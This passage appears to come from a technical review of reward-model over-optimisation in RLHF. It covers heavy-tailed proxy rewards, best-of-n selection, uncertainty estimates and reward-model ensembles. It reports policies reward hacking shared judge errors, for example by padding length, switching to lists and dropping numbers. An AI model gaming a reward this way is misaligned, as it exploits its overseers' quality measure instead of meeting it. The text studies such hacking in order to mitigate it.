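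Best-of-n responds to errors differently from a KL penalty because it uses only the proxy's ranking of the answers. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three answers with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy scores the worst answer just 0.02 above the best. Under a KL penalty, the penalty weight L would have to fall to about 0.006 before the worst answer became as likely as the best. Best-of-n selects the worst answer whenever it appears among the samples. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, then drops to 0.65 with 35, when the worst answer is selected half the time.

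### Heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to stop a policy from moving far enough to find such errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

If a proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. Changing the policy so that they occur once in 1,000 responses raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5, but the KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.013 nats because 99.9% of the output is almost unchanged. Making rewards above one million occur once in a million responses gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), a gain of 1 made in this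 way requires a KL divergence of about 1 nat however high the threshold.

A policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. If the true reward has a light tail, such a policy is no better than the reference model, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small change in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit.

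Tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, suggest that their rewards have light tails. The rewards for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Rewards for random strings of tokens were normal for the smaller model, but the result was unclear for the larger one. The tests also included a search for strings that the larger model scored highly. Giving the best string found in 1% of responses would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, however, and both models are small by 2026 standards.

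If tails are light, something else must explain the fall in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues think it is dependence between the error and the true reward, and they give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In the example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, because only these can receive a proxy reward above their true reward. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models instead had heavier tails than the open ones.

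Heavy tails and dependence together can be worse than either alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and shows that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi later constructed an example of the strong form in which large errors fall mainly on bad outcomes. In one version, doubling the proxy threshold cuts the expected true value to a quarter, and as the threshold keeps rising, the expected true value approaches the lowest possible value. In their example, a lighter tail makes the decline faster, so the weight of the tail alone is not a reliable measure of danger.

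Developers can avoid the heavy-tail problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range, as a rubric score does. They can also replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps proxy reward bounded for a broad class of heavy tails. Neither option ensures that true reward rises. In the three-response example, no reward is above 4, but true reward still collapses.

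### When decline is inevitable

As n grows, best-of-n selects from an ever narrower band at the top of the proxy's ranking of possible responses. If average true reward falls towards the top of that ranking, drawing more samples must eventually lower the average true reward of the selected response.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* builds on this to give a condition under which true reward rises and then falls as optimisation increases. True reward must increase with the proxy score at the bottom of the ranking and decrease with it at the top. The proof assumes that the proxy never gives two responses the same score, and that true reward is bounded and varies smoothly near both ends of the ranking. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but under its own conditions this holds only for proxies where true reward falls as the proxy score rises at the top of the ranking.

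The claim that the curve changes direction at most once also needs a stronger assumption than the paper makes. Suppose true reward is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 above that, and 1 again in the top 0.01%. The average true reward is 0.49 with one sample, 0.92 with seven, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking.

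The paper also tested a proxy that was wrong only for the highest-scoring responses. The researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the true reward for all but these, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. As n increased, best-of-n first improved and then got worse. Even when the error affected only the top 5%, a softer selection rule, tuned using the true reward, beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% from about 50 samples onwards.

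### What a remedy has to detect

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that over-optimisation in reinforcement learning comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses. It compares proxies that reverse the order of the best responses with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. Suppose true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each proxy reverses the order of a tenth of the responses. Both proxies then rank 99% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-100 gives an average true reward of 0.99 when the bottom tenth is reversed and 0.91 when the top tenth is.

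A proxy can therefore be highly accurate on the initial policy's responses just before it fails. In the three-response example, among pairs whose responses differ in quality, the proxy correctly ranks 96% of those from the reference model but 1.5% of those from the policy trained at L = 0.5. The proxy is the same, but flawed responses have risen from 1% of the output to 88%.

A remedy has to lower the proxy's scores for rare flawed responses or keep the policy away from them. Correcting the labels on ordinary pairs would do neither, since the proxy already ranks those pairs correctly. Collecting more labels at random would help only slowly, because one pair in 50 from the reference model contains a flawed response. An uncertainty signal helps against over-optimisation to the extent that it picks out the pairs that contain flawed responses, even though the proxy gives those responses its highest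 score.

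## What do disagreement and confidence measure?

A reward can be unreliable because the reward model was trained on too little relevant data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels would reduce it. A preference can also be hard to predict because people disagree about which response is better, or mislabel some pairs. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not remove it. The rare flawed responses behind over-optimisation are mainly an epistemic problem, so selecting pairs with a signal that tracks aleatoric uncertainty will often yield the wrong ones.

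### One model's confidence

The reward gap takes the least compute to measure because it needs only one reward model. Many methods treat a small gap as low confidence in the label.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers can be near zero for two different reasons. If two correct answers differ only in wording, people would split evenly between them, and the reward model should score them equally. If one of two programs contains a bug that the reward model cannot detect, every competent reviewer would choose the other program. The gap is the same in both cases, but more labels would help only with the bug.

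A reward model can also be wrong when the gap between its scores is large. In the earlier three-response example, the proxy gave the flawed response 4 and the good one 1, which is 95% confidence in the wrong answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the usual labels, which record only the winner, make a reward model's predicted probabilities less trustworthy. A response that 51% of people prefer gets the same label as one that 99% prefer. They suggest keeping the percentages and training the model to minimise the squared difference between them and its predictions, known as the Brier score.

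Some reward models have a second output that predicts a variance for each reward. A high variance pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) interprets this variance as aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity in the human data. Training fits the variance to the scatter in the labels, so it may not be high for text unlike anything in the training set. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures aleatoric uncertainty more directly, by asking several people about the same item and computing the variance of their answers, but this means paying for every repeated judgement.

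### The spread of several models

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, developers usually train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Where the data determine the reward, models with different random starting points should reach similar scores. Where the data leave it open, they may extrapolate differently. With K members, the usual measure is the standard deviation

u = √[ Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ],

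where r_k is the reward from member k and r̄ is the average. The members can differ in several ways:

- **Separate reward models.** Each has its own random seed and sometimes its own resample of the training data. This is the most expensive option, because policy optimisation has to keep all of them in memory.
- **Low-rank adapters (LoRA).** The members share one large model, whose weights stay fixed, and each adds a small set of trainable weights throughout its layers.
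- **Output heads.** Several small networks each convert the hidden state of one fixed language model, also called the embedding, into a reward.
- **Dropout.** A single model scores the response many times, with a different random part of its embedding switched off each time.

The spread is meaningful only if the members score on the same scale. Members that agree on every comparison can still differ by a constant, which inflates the spread. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls the rewards towards zero. Another solution is to measure the spread of the gap in reward between two responses, because the constants cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other.

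A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the spread in rewards. If the members' rewards are normally distributed, the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of members. Hahami and colleagues put this at about 71% for five members. The same formula gives 32% for 20 members and 10% for 201. When a developer ranks responses by how much five models disagree, much of the ranking may be due to chance.

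### A Bayesian last layer

It is also possible to calculate epistemic uncertainty without training several models. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z. A Bayesian last layer starts from a normal distribution over possible weights and narrows it using the training pairs. The uncertainty of a reward is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, the sum covers all training pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that sets the initial uncertainty. The matrix H records the directions in which the training pairs differed. For example, take embeddings of two numbers, λ = 1, and 99 pairs that differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. A response with embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty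 of 1.

This is the simplified version in *RewardUQ*, which leaves out a weight for each pair to save computation. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses does not change H, so with fixed embeddings the uncertainty is the same whichever response the annotators preferred. It measures how unfamiliar a response is, not whether the annotators agreed.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a closely related formula during PPO, using a gold model with 13 billion parameters and a proxy with 7 billion. Every ten steps they recorded the policy's responses, both rewards and the uncertainty. On a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly the same total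 size as the proxy, tracked the gap less well, especially on summarisation, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not fix this. Uncertainty and error both tend to grow during a run, so some of the relationship may only reflect how long the policy has been trained. To correct a reward, a developer needs a signal that also separates good responses from flawed ones at the same step.

### Doubt within members and disagreement between them

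When each member of an ensemble predicts a probability, one can split the total uncertainty exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For a choice between two responses, it runs from 0 when the prediction is certain to 0.69 nats when it is 50%. Under the usual reading, which *RewardUQ* sets out, the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part and disagreement is the epistemic part. Consider three invented pairs:

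| Predicted chance that response a wins | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from every member | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95% from half the members, 5% from the other half | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 95% from every member | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same averaged probability but different levels of disagreement, and new labels are more likely to help with the middle row. The bottom row might be an easy pair or a mistake that every member makes.

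Disagreement can be a poor guide to which decisions are wrong. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 yes-or-no classifiers, where a reviewer could check 10% of the decisions. In all 40 settings, checking the cases with the most disagreement caught fewer errors than checking those with the highest total entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Each member's prediction combined an ambiguity shared by all members with some noise of its own. Adding members averages out the individual noise, so the remaining errors come increasingly from the shared ambiguity, which does not make the members disagree. The simulation used no trained models, and it measured how well each signal finds wrong decisions, not how well it picks the most useful examples to label.

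### Which uncertainty method works best?

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty: 20 output heads, 8 LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and 20 dropout passes through a DPO-trained policy, whose implicit reward served as the score. The researchers trained each on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models or Skywork versions of them already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They evaluated the results on RewardBench, whose preference pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning.

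Each method gave every response an interval, its reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. A good method should be confident about many of its correct predictions and few of its incorrect ones, and the study combined these aims in a ranking score:

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. The researchers also measured calibration by checking how closely the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies and whether those frequencies fell within the predicted bounds.

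The choice of starting model had the largest effect. Output heads and the Bayesian last layer rely on embeddings from a fixed model, and both did much better with the Skywork models than with the general-purpose ones. LoRA and dropout did better than these two methods when the starting model was general-purpose, because they also train the underlying model. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the output heads when trained on the 62,000-pair dataset. The ranking score improved by smaller amounts as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Average calibration error was similar across methods and mostly below 10 percentage points.

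However, the ranking score partly measures ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of the correct predictions and 4 of the incorrect ones, which gives it a score of 0.37. If it were confident about every prediction, it would score 0.40, even though it would provide no information about uncertainty. The researchers guarded against this by requiring reasonable calibration when they chose training settings. The intervals also depended on a multiplier, which was 2 for output heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer.

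*RewardUQ* left out policy optimisation to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. Its results therefore concern a fixed set of responses and do not establish which method would best detect the unusual responses that an optimised policy produces.

### What averaging leaves behind

All ensemble methods depend on the members making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what happens when they make the same ones. Suppose J judges score a response on a common scale, and each judge's score is the response's true quality plus an error. For any single response,

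average squared error = (average error)² + disagreement,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If five judges overrate a response by 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, the average squared error is 4.4. The average error of 2 accounts for 4 of that, and disagreement for only 0.4. If their errors were instead 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, disagreement would still be 0.4, although the average score would be exactly right.

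The errors of the J judges form a vector with one coordinate per judge. It has one component along (1, 1, …, 1), which is the error all the judges share, and one perpendicular to that, whose coordinates sum to zero. Disagreement measures only the perpendicular component. Averaging the judges' scores removes that component and leaves the shared error.

Now suppose that each judge's error has an average of zero and a variance of s² across responses, and that the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error, and the rest of s² is the expected disagreement:

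Var(mean error) = s² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

expected disagreement = s² (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

The two always add up to s². For five judges with s² = 1:

| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ensemble with a correlation of 0.8 shows one-fifth as much disagreement as the ensemble with a correlation of 0, so a developer might trust it more, although the variance of its mean error is more than four times as high. Adding judges would hardly help, because that variance cannot fall below ρs², which is 0.80 here.

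Disagreement can also be high for harmless reasons. If one judge gives every response to a particular prompt two extra points, disagreement rises, but the ranking of the responses by average score stays the same. Putting the judges on a common scale across the whole dataset does not remove offsets that vary by prompt.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that neither disagreement nor any more sophisticated statistic based only on the judges' scores can find the shared error without further assumptions. If we add some amount h to the assumed true quality of a response and subtract h from every judge's error, the scores stay the same, so any calculation based on them gives the same result.

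If five judges all give a padded answer a score of 4, its true quality may be 4, or it may be −1 with all five judges overrating it by 5. Eisenstein and colleagues observed that policies find shared errors of this kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that the error in a reward is no larger than some function of the measured uncertainty. A shared error can break this assumption without showing in the scores.

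Finding shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as verified answers or human judgements. Another reward model can also serve as a reference, but its errors distort the result. If the reference has an independent error with variance t², the estimated variance of the judges' shared error rises by t², while their disagreement does not change. Two references with independent errors solve this in principle. Each reference gives a set of estimated judge errors, and averaging the product of the two sets cancels the references' errors. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. One noisy reference gave estimates of up to 1.63, and two gave about 0.62.

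Independent references may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The measured loss in quality from choosing the response the ensemble ranked highest therefore depended heavily on which reference they used.

Logical structure can sometimes replace outside labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted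 were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

A similar check for preference judges would present two responses in both orders, to expose a judge that always picks whichever comes first. A group of judges that consistently prefer padded answers would still pass, because their choices never contradict one another.

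### How search exploits shared error

Optimisation makes shared error more harmful, because it selects the responses that the judges overrate most. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the mean error and the errors are light-tailed in a precise sense (sub-Gaussian, with v as the constant), the average amount by which the selected response's score exceeds its true quality is at most

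√(2v · log K),

plus any average offset for the prompt. The expected loss in quality compared with the best of the K candidates is at most twice this amount, and the offset does not affect it.

The proof bounds the largest error among all K candidates, since the selected response cannot have a larger one. It also covers judges that mainly overrate bad responses, because it doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. For the five judges above and 100 candidates, the limit is 1.4 if their errors are uncorrelated and 2.8 if the correlation is 0.8. With 10,000 candidates, both limits are √2 times higher. Best-of-K has a KL divergence of roughly log K − 1 nats, so the limit grows at about the same rate as the √KL in the scaling laws.

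Rare, large errors make the formula unsafe to use with an ordinary variance estimate. In the three-response example, the proxy overrates 1% of the initial responses by 5 and scores the others correctly, so the error variance is about 0.25. With that variance, the formula gives a limit of 1.5 for 100 candidates. The real average is about 3, because 63% of such batches contain a flawed response and the proxy always selects it. The theorem still holds, but its constant must be more than ten times the variance. Afrin and Shihab likewise warn that variances and correlations alone do not justify the bound.

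### How much error do real judges share?

Afrin and Shihab tested up to four reward models from three families as judges of responses from two small language models. They used a separate reward model as the reference for quality. Because the judges' errors were correlated, the four were worth only about 1.5 independent judges. Errors in the reference would look like errors shared by the judges, so 1.5 may understate their independence. In another test with two judges, the best-fitting correlation was about 0.65. That fit predicted a disagreement of 0.147, but the researchers measured 0.176.

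Using four judges instead of one reduced score inflation much more than it improved the choice of response. The amount by which the selected response's score exceeded its reference quality fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality compared with the best of 32 candidates fell only from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

A further test used school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. Averaging five judges raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points compared with single judges, to 10%. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, so the ensemble usually failed to select a correct answer when one was available. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use checked answers to guarantee a limit on the error, but they had only 80 pairs of candidates and estimate that a useful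 limit would take about 100,000. All the models were small by 2026 standards. A pilot that used disagreement to select DPO training data was inconclusive.

Stronger judges share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

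All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong, so unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. Kohli chose a sample with many questions on which people disagreed, which might explain some of the shared errors, but differences in difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. On a task closer to reward modelling, choosing between two responses from RewardBench, the nine judges were again equivalent to about two independent ones.

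Developers often choose judges from different model families, hoping they will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

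Reducing the correlation between judges' errors has a small benefit because even independent judges sometimes make the same mistake. Two judges that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. They would both accept 9.8% if the correlation were 0.36, and 8.2% if it were 0.26. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the share that both accept from 9.8% to 4.2%. Replacing a judge with a less accurate one from another family can therefore easily increase the share of false claims that both accept.

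Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models both accepted. With labelled examples from the same dataset, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time. On new datasets this fell to 64–66%, where chance is 50%. The detector worked about as well with one model's activations as with both, and a classifier trained to recognise true claims outperformed the detector.

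## Does penalising doubtful rewards stop over-optimisation?

Lowering a response's reward when several reward models disagree about it usually delays over-optimisation, and in some experiments it prevented any decline in gold reward. This penalty fails when all the models score the same bad response too highly.

### Combining five scores into one reward

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores r_1, …, r_k of an ensemble into a single reward:

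mean: R = r̄ = (1/k) Σ r_i

worst case: R = the lowest r_i

variance-penalised: R = r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_i − r̄)²

The coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty. The flawed response in the three-response example has a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 4. If four of five models make this error and the fifth scores the response correctly, the scores are 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, with a mean of 3. Their squared distances from the mean are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, so the variance is 4. With λ = 0.75, the penalised reward is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0.

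| Response | Scores | True reward | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Flawed, one model correct | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Flawed, no model correct | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Training on the mean would favour the flawed response over the good one even when one of the five models scores the flawed one correctly. The worst-case rule ranks the two correctly in that case, and so does the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.56. None of these rules helps when all five models make the error.

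The worst-case rule has no coefficient to tune, but it needs scores on a common scale. If one model scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, its score will nearly always be the lowest, and the ensemble is effectively a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this with a loss term similar to the one in *RewardUQ*.

### How pessimistic should the penalty be?

Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who replaces the ensemble's distribution of scores with a less favourable one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary can push the average score plus this cost down to

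r̃ = −β · log [ (1/k) Σ exp(−r_i/β) ].

When β is very large, the adversary is penalised too heavily to change the weights, so r̃ equals the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², r̃ is the mean minus σ²/(2β), so it matches the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

If five models give scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, the exact formula gives 2.78 at β = 10 and the variance penalty gives 2.80. At β = 0.1 the exact value is −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −17, far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution in more detail.

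Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the training objective's own KL coefficient as β, which would leave nothing to tune. This can imply a far larger penalty than those that have worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in a PPO experiment, but the formula gives λ = 50 for their favoured KL coefficient of 0.01. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not match.

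The reason to lower the reward of uncertain responses is that optimisation selects for overrated ones. Uncertainty does not by itself justify a lower reward. In the same analysis, a Bayesian calculation that averages over the possible rewards raises the reward of uncertain responses, by σ²/(2β) when those rewards are normally distributed.

### Results with a gold model

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, then trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the labels. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble contained five models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training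 examples.

The best-of-n experiments went up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies and correct labels, ensembles ended with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the single-model average. With noisy labels, the gain reached about 75%. Gold reward did not decline at any n under the worst-case and variance-penalised rewards, but using the ensemble's mean reward led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. These percentages compare results at the largest n, after over-optimisation had hurt the single models. A developer who stopped at a single model's peak would gain less from an ensemble.

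Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalised rewards reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended with a much lower gold reward. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before it over-optimised the proxy reward.

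The penalty seems to work by keeping the policy among responses that the models score similarly. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised reward. Going from three models to four improved the results noticeably, and adding a fifth made little difference. The gains from ensembles persisted with larger proxy reward models and more training data.

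### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant replies. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained a T5 language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which produced sets of 25 reward models. From these sets they built ensembles of five models, and compared those whose members came from different pretraining runs with those whose members shared a run.

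The pretraining seed had a large effect that ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet given the same 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model also scored its choices higher than models from other runs did, so their scores were less likely to reveal its errors.

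For summaries selected by best-of-n, the researchers measured how often a larger reward model preferred the result to a summary from the initial policy. With three-billion-parameter models and the mean as the combining rule, the win rates were:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
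| Single model (average) | 85.3% |

A prompted PaLM 2 model, used as a separate judge, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models on both tasks. For assistant replies, its preferences did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble.

More pessimism did not generally help. Averaging the models' scores usually gave the best or nearly the best results. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, did worse overall than the alternatives, although pessimistic rules did slightly better with small models on summaries. One likely reason is that a single model can block a good response by underrating it. If each of five models independently had a 20% chance of underrating a good response, at least one would do so 67% of the time.

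Reinforcement learning produced clear over-optimisation. Scores from the larger reward model fell in runs with single models and in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles, but with pretraining ensembles they fell only when the reward models were the smallest size. Scores from the PaLM 2 judge showed more decline than those from the larger reward model. The judge had not been trained on the preference data, so it probably shared fewer of the proxies' errors.

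### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewards

The same researchers found that policies trained against the mean of a pretraining ensemble wrote roughly 50% of their replies in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. The share was also about 50% for policies trained separately against three of the ensemble's five members.

Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but training pushed the length far beyond anything in the preference data. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer errors. Training against any single member of the ensemble had the same effect. These measurements cover features of the text, so they do not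 show how much each change harmed quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models is a good guide near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but is too low far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The worst-case rule doesn't protect against this, because the lowest score rises with the others.

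A penalty for unusual responses could still work where the models agree. In best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers a response's reward more the less typical it is of the initial policy. This may also penalise unusually good responses, since they can be atypical too.

### Why the two studies differ

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can effectively counter over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. More varied ensembles in the first study cannot explain the difference, because its models shared a pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles with and without a shared pretraining run and still found reward hacking.

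The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. In the first study, the gold model both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so any bias in it counted as true quality. The deliberate errors were randomly reversed labels, which tend to average out or make the models disagree. Human labels also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every model trained on them can learn to exaggerate those tendencies in the same way.

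The studies also optimised differently. Coste and colleagues tracked rewards during a PPO run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL coefficient. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest-reward responses available at its KL divergence. In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues went much further, reaching a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, compared with about 3.2 for summaries in the other study. This left more room for performance to decline with a single reward model and for ensembles to help.

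### What averaging converges to

Suppose each reward model in an ensemble is an independent draw from the same random training process, and let m(x, y) be the average reward that the process would give a response over infinitely many runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved in 2026 that, as the number of models n grows, the true reward of the policy that is ideal for the ensemble's mean approaches the true reward of the policy that is ideal for m. The expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

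In the proof, Monteiro Paes and colleagues take their bound on the loss caused by a small average error and apply it to the difference between m and the mean of n independent models. The root-mean-square size of that difference is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many models. The bound is very loose when the KL penalty is weak, so the theorem may guarantee very little for an ensemble of five. They did not test ensembles experimentally.

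As the ensemble grows, its policy converges to the policy for m, which is the right policy if m equals the true reward. If the training process has a consistent bias, the policy converges to one with the same bias. This also suggests why varying the pretraining seed helps. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model converges to the average for that model, including its particular errors. Using several pretraining runs averages over those errors but keeps any that come from the preference data.

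The three-response example shows how much depends on how common an error is. Suppose each of five models independently has some chance of giving the flawed response 4 instead of −1, and scores the other responses correctly. At a KL penalty of L = 0.5, the ideal policies have these expected true rewards:

| Chance that a model makes the error | Single model | Mean of five | Worst case of five |
|---|---|---|---|
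| 20% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 80% | −0.44 | −0.09 | 0.34 |
| 100% | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

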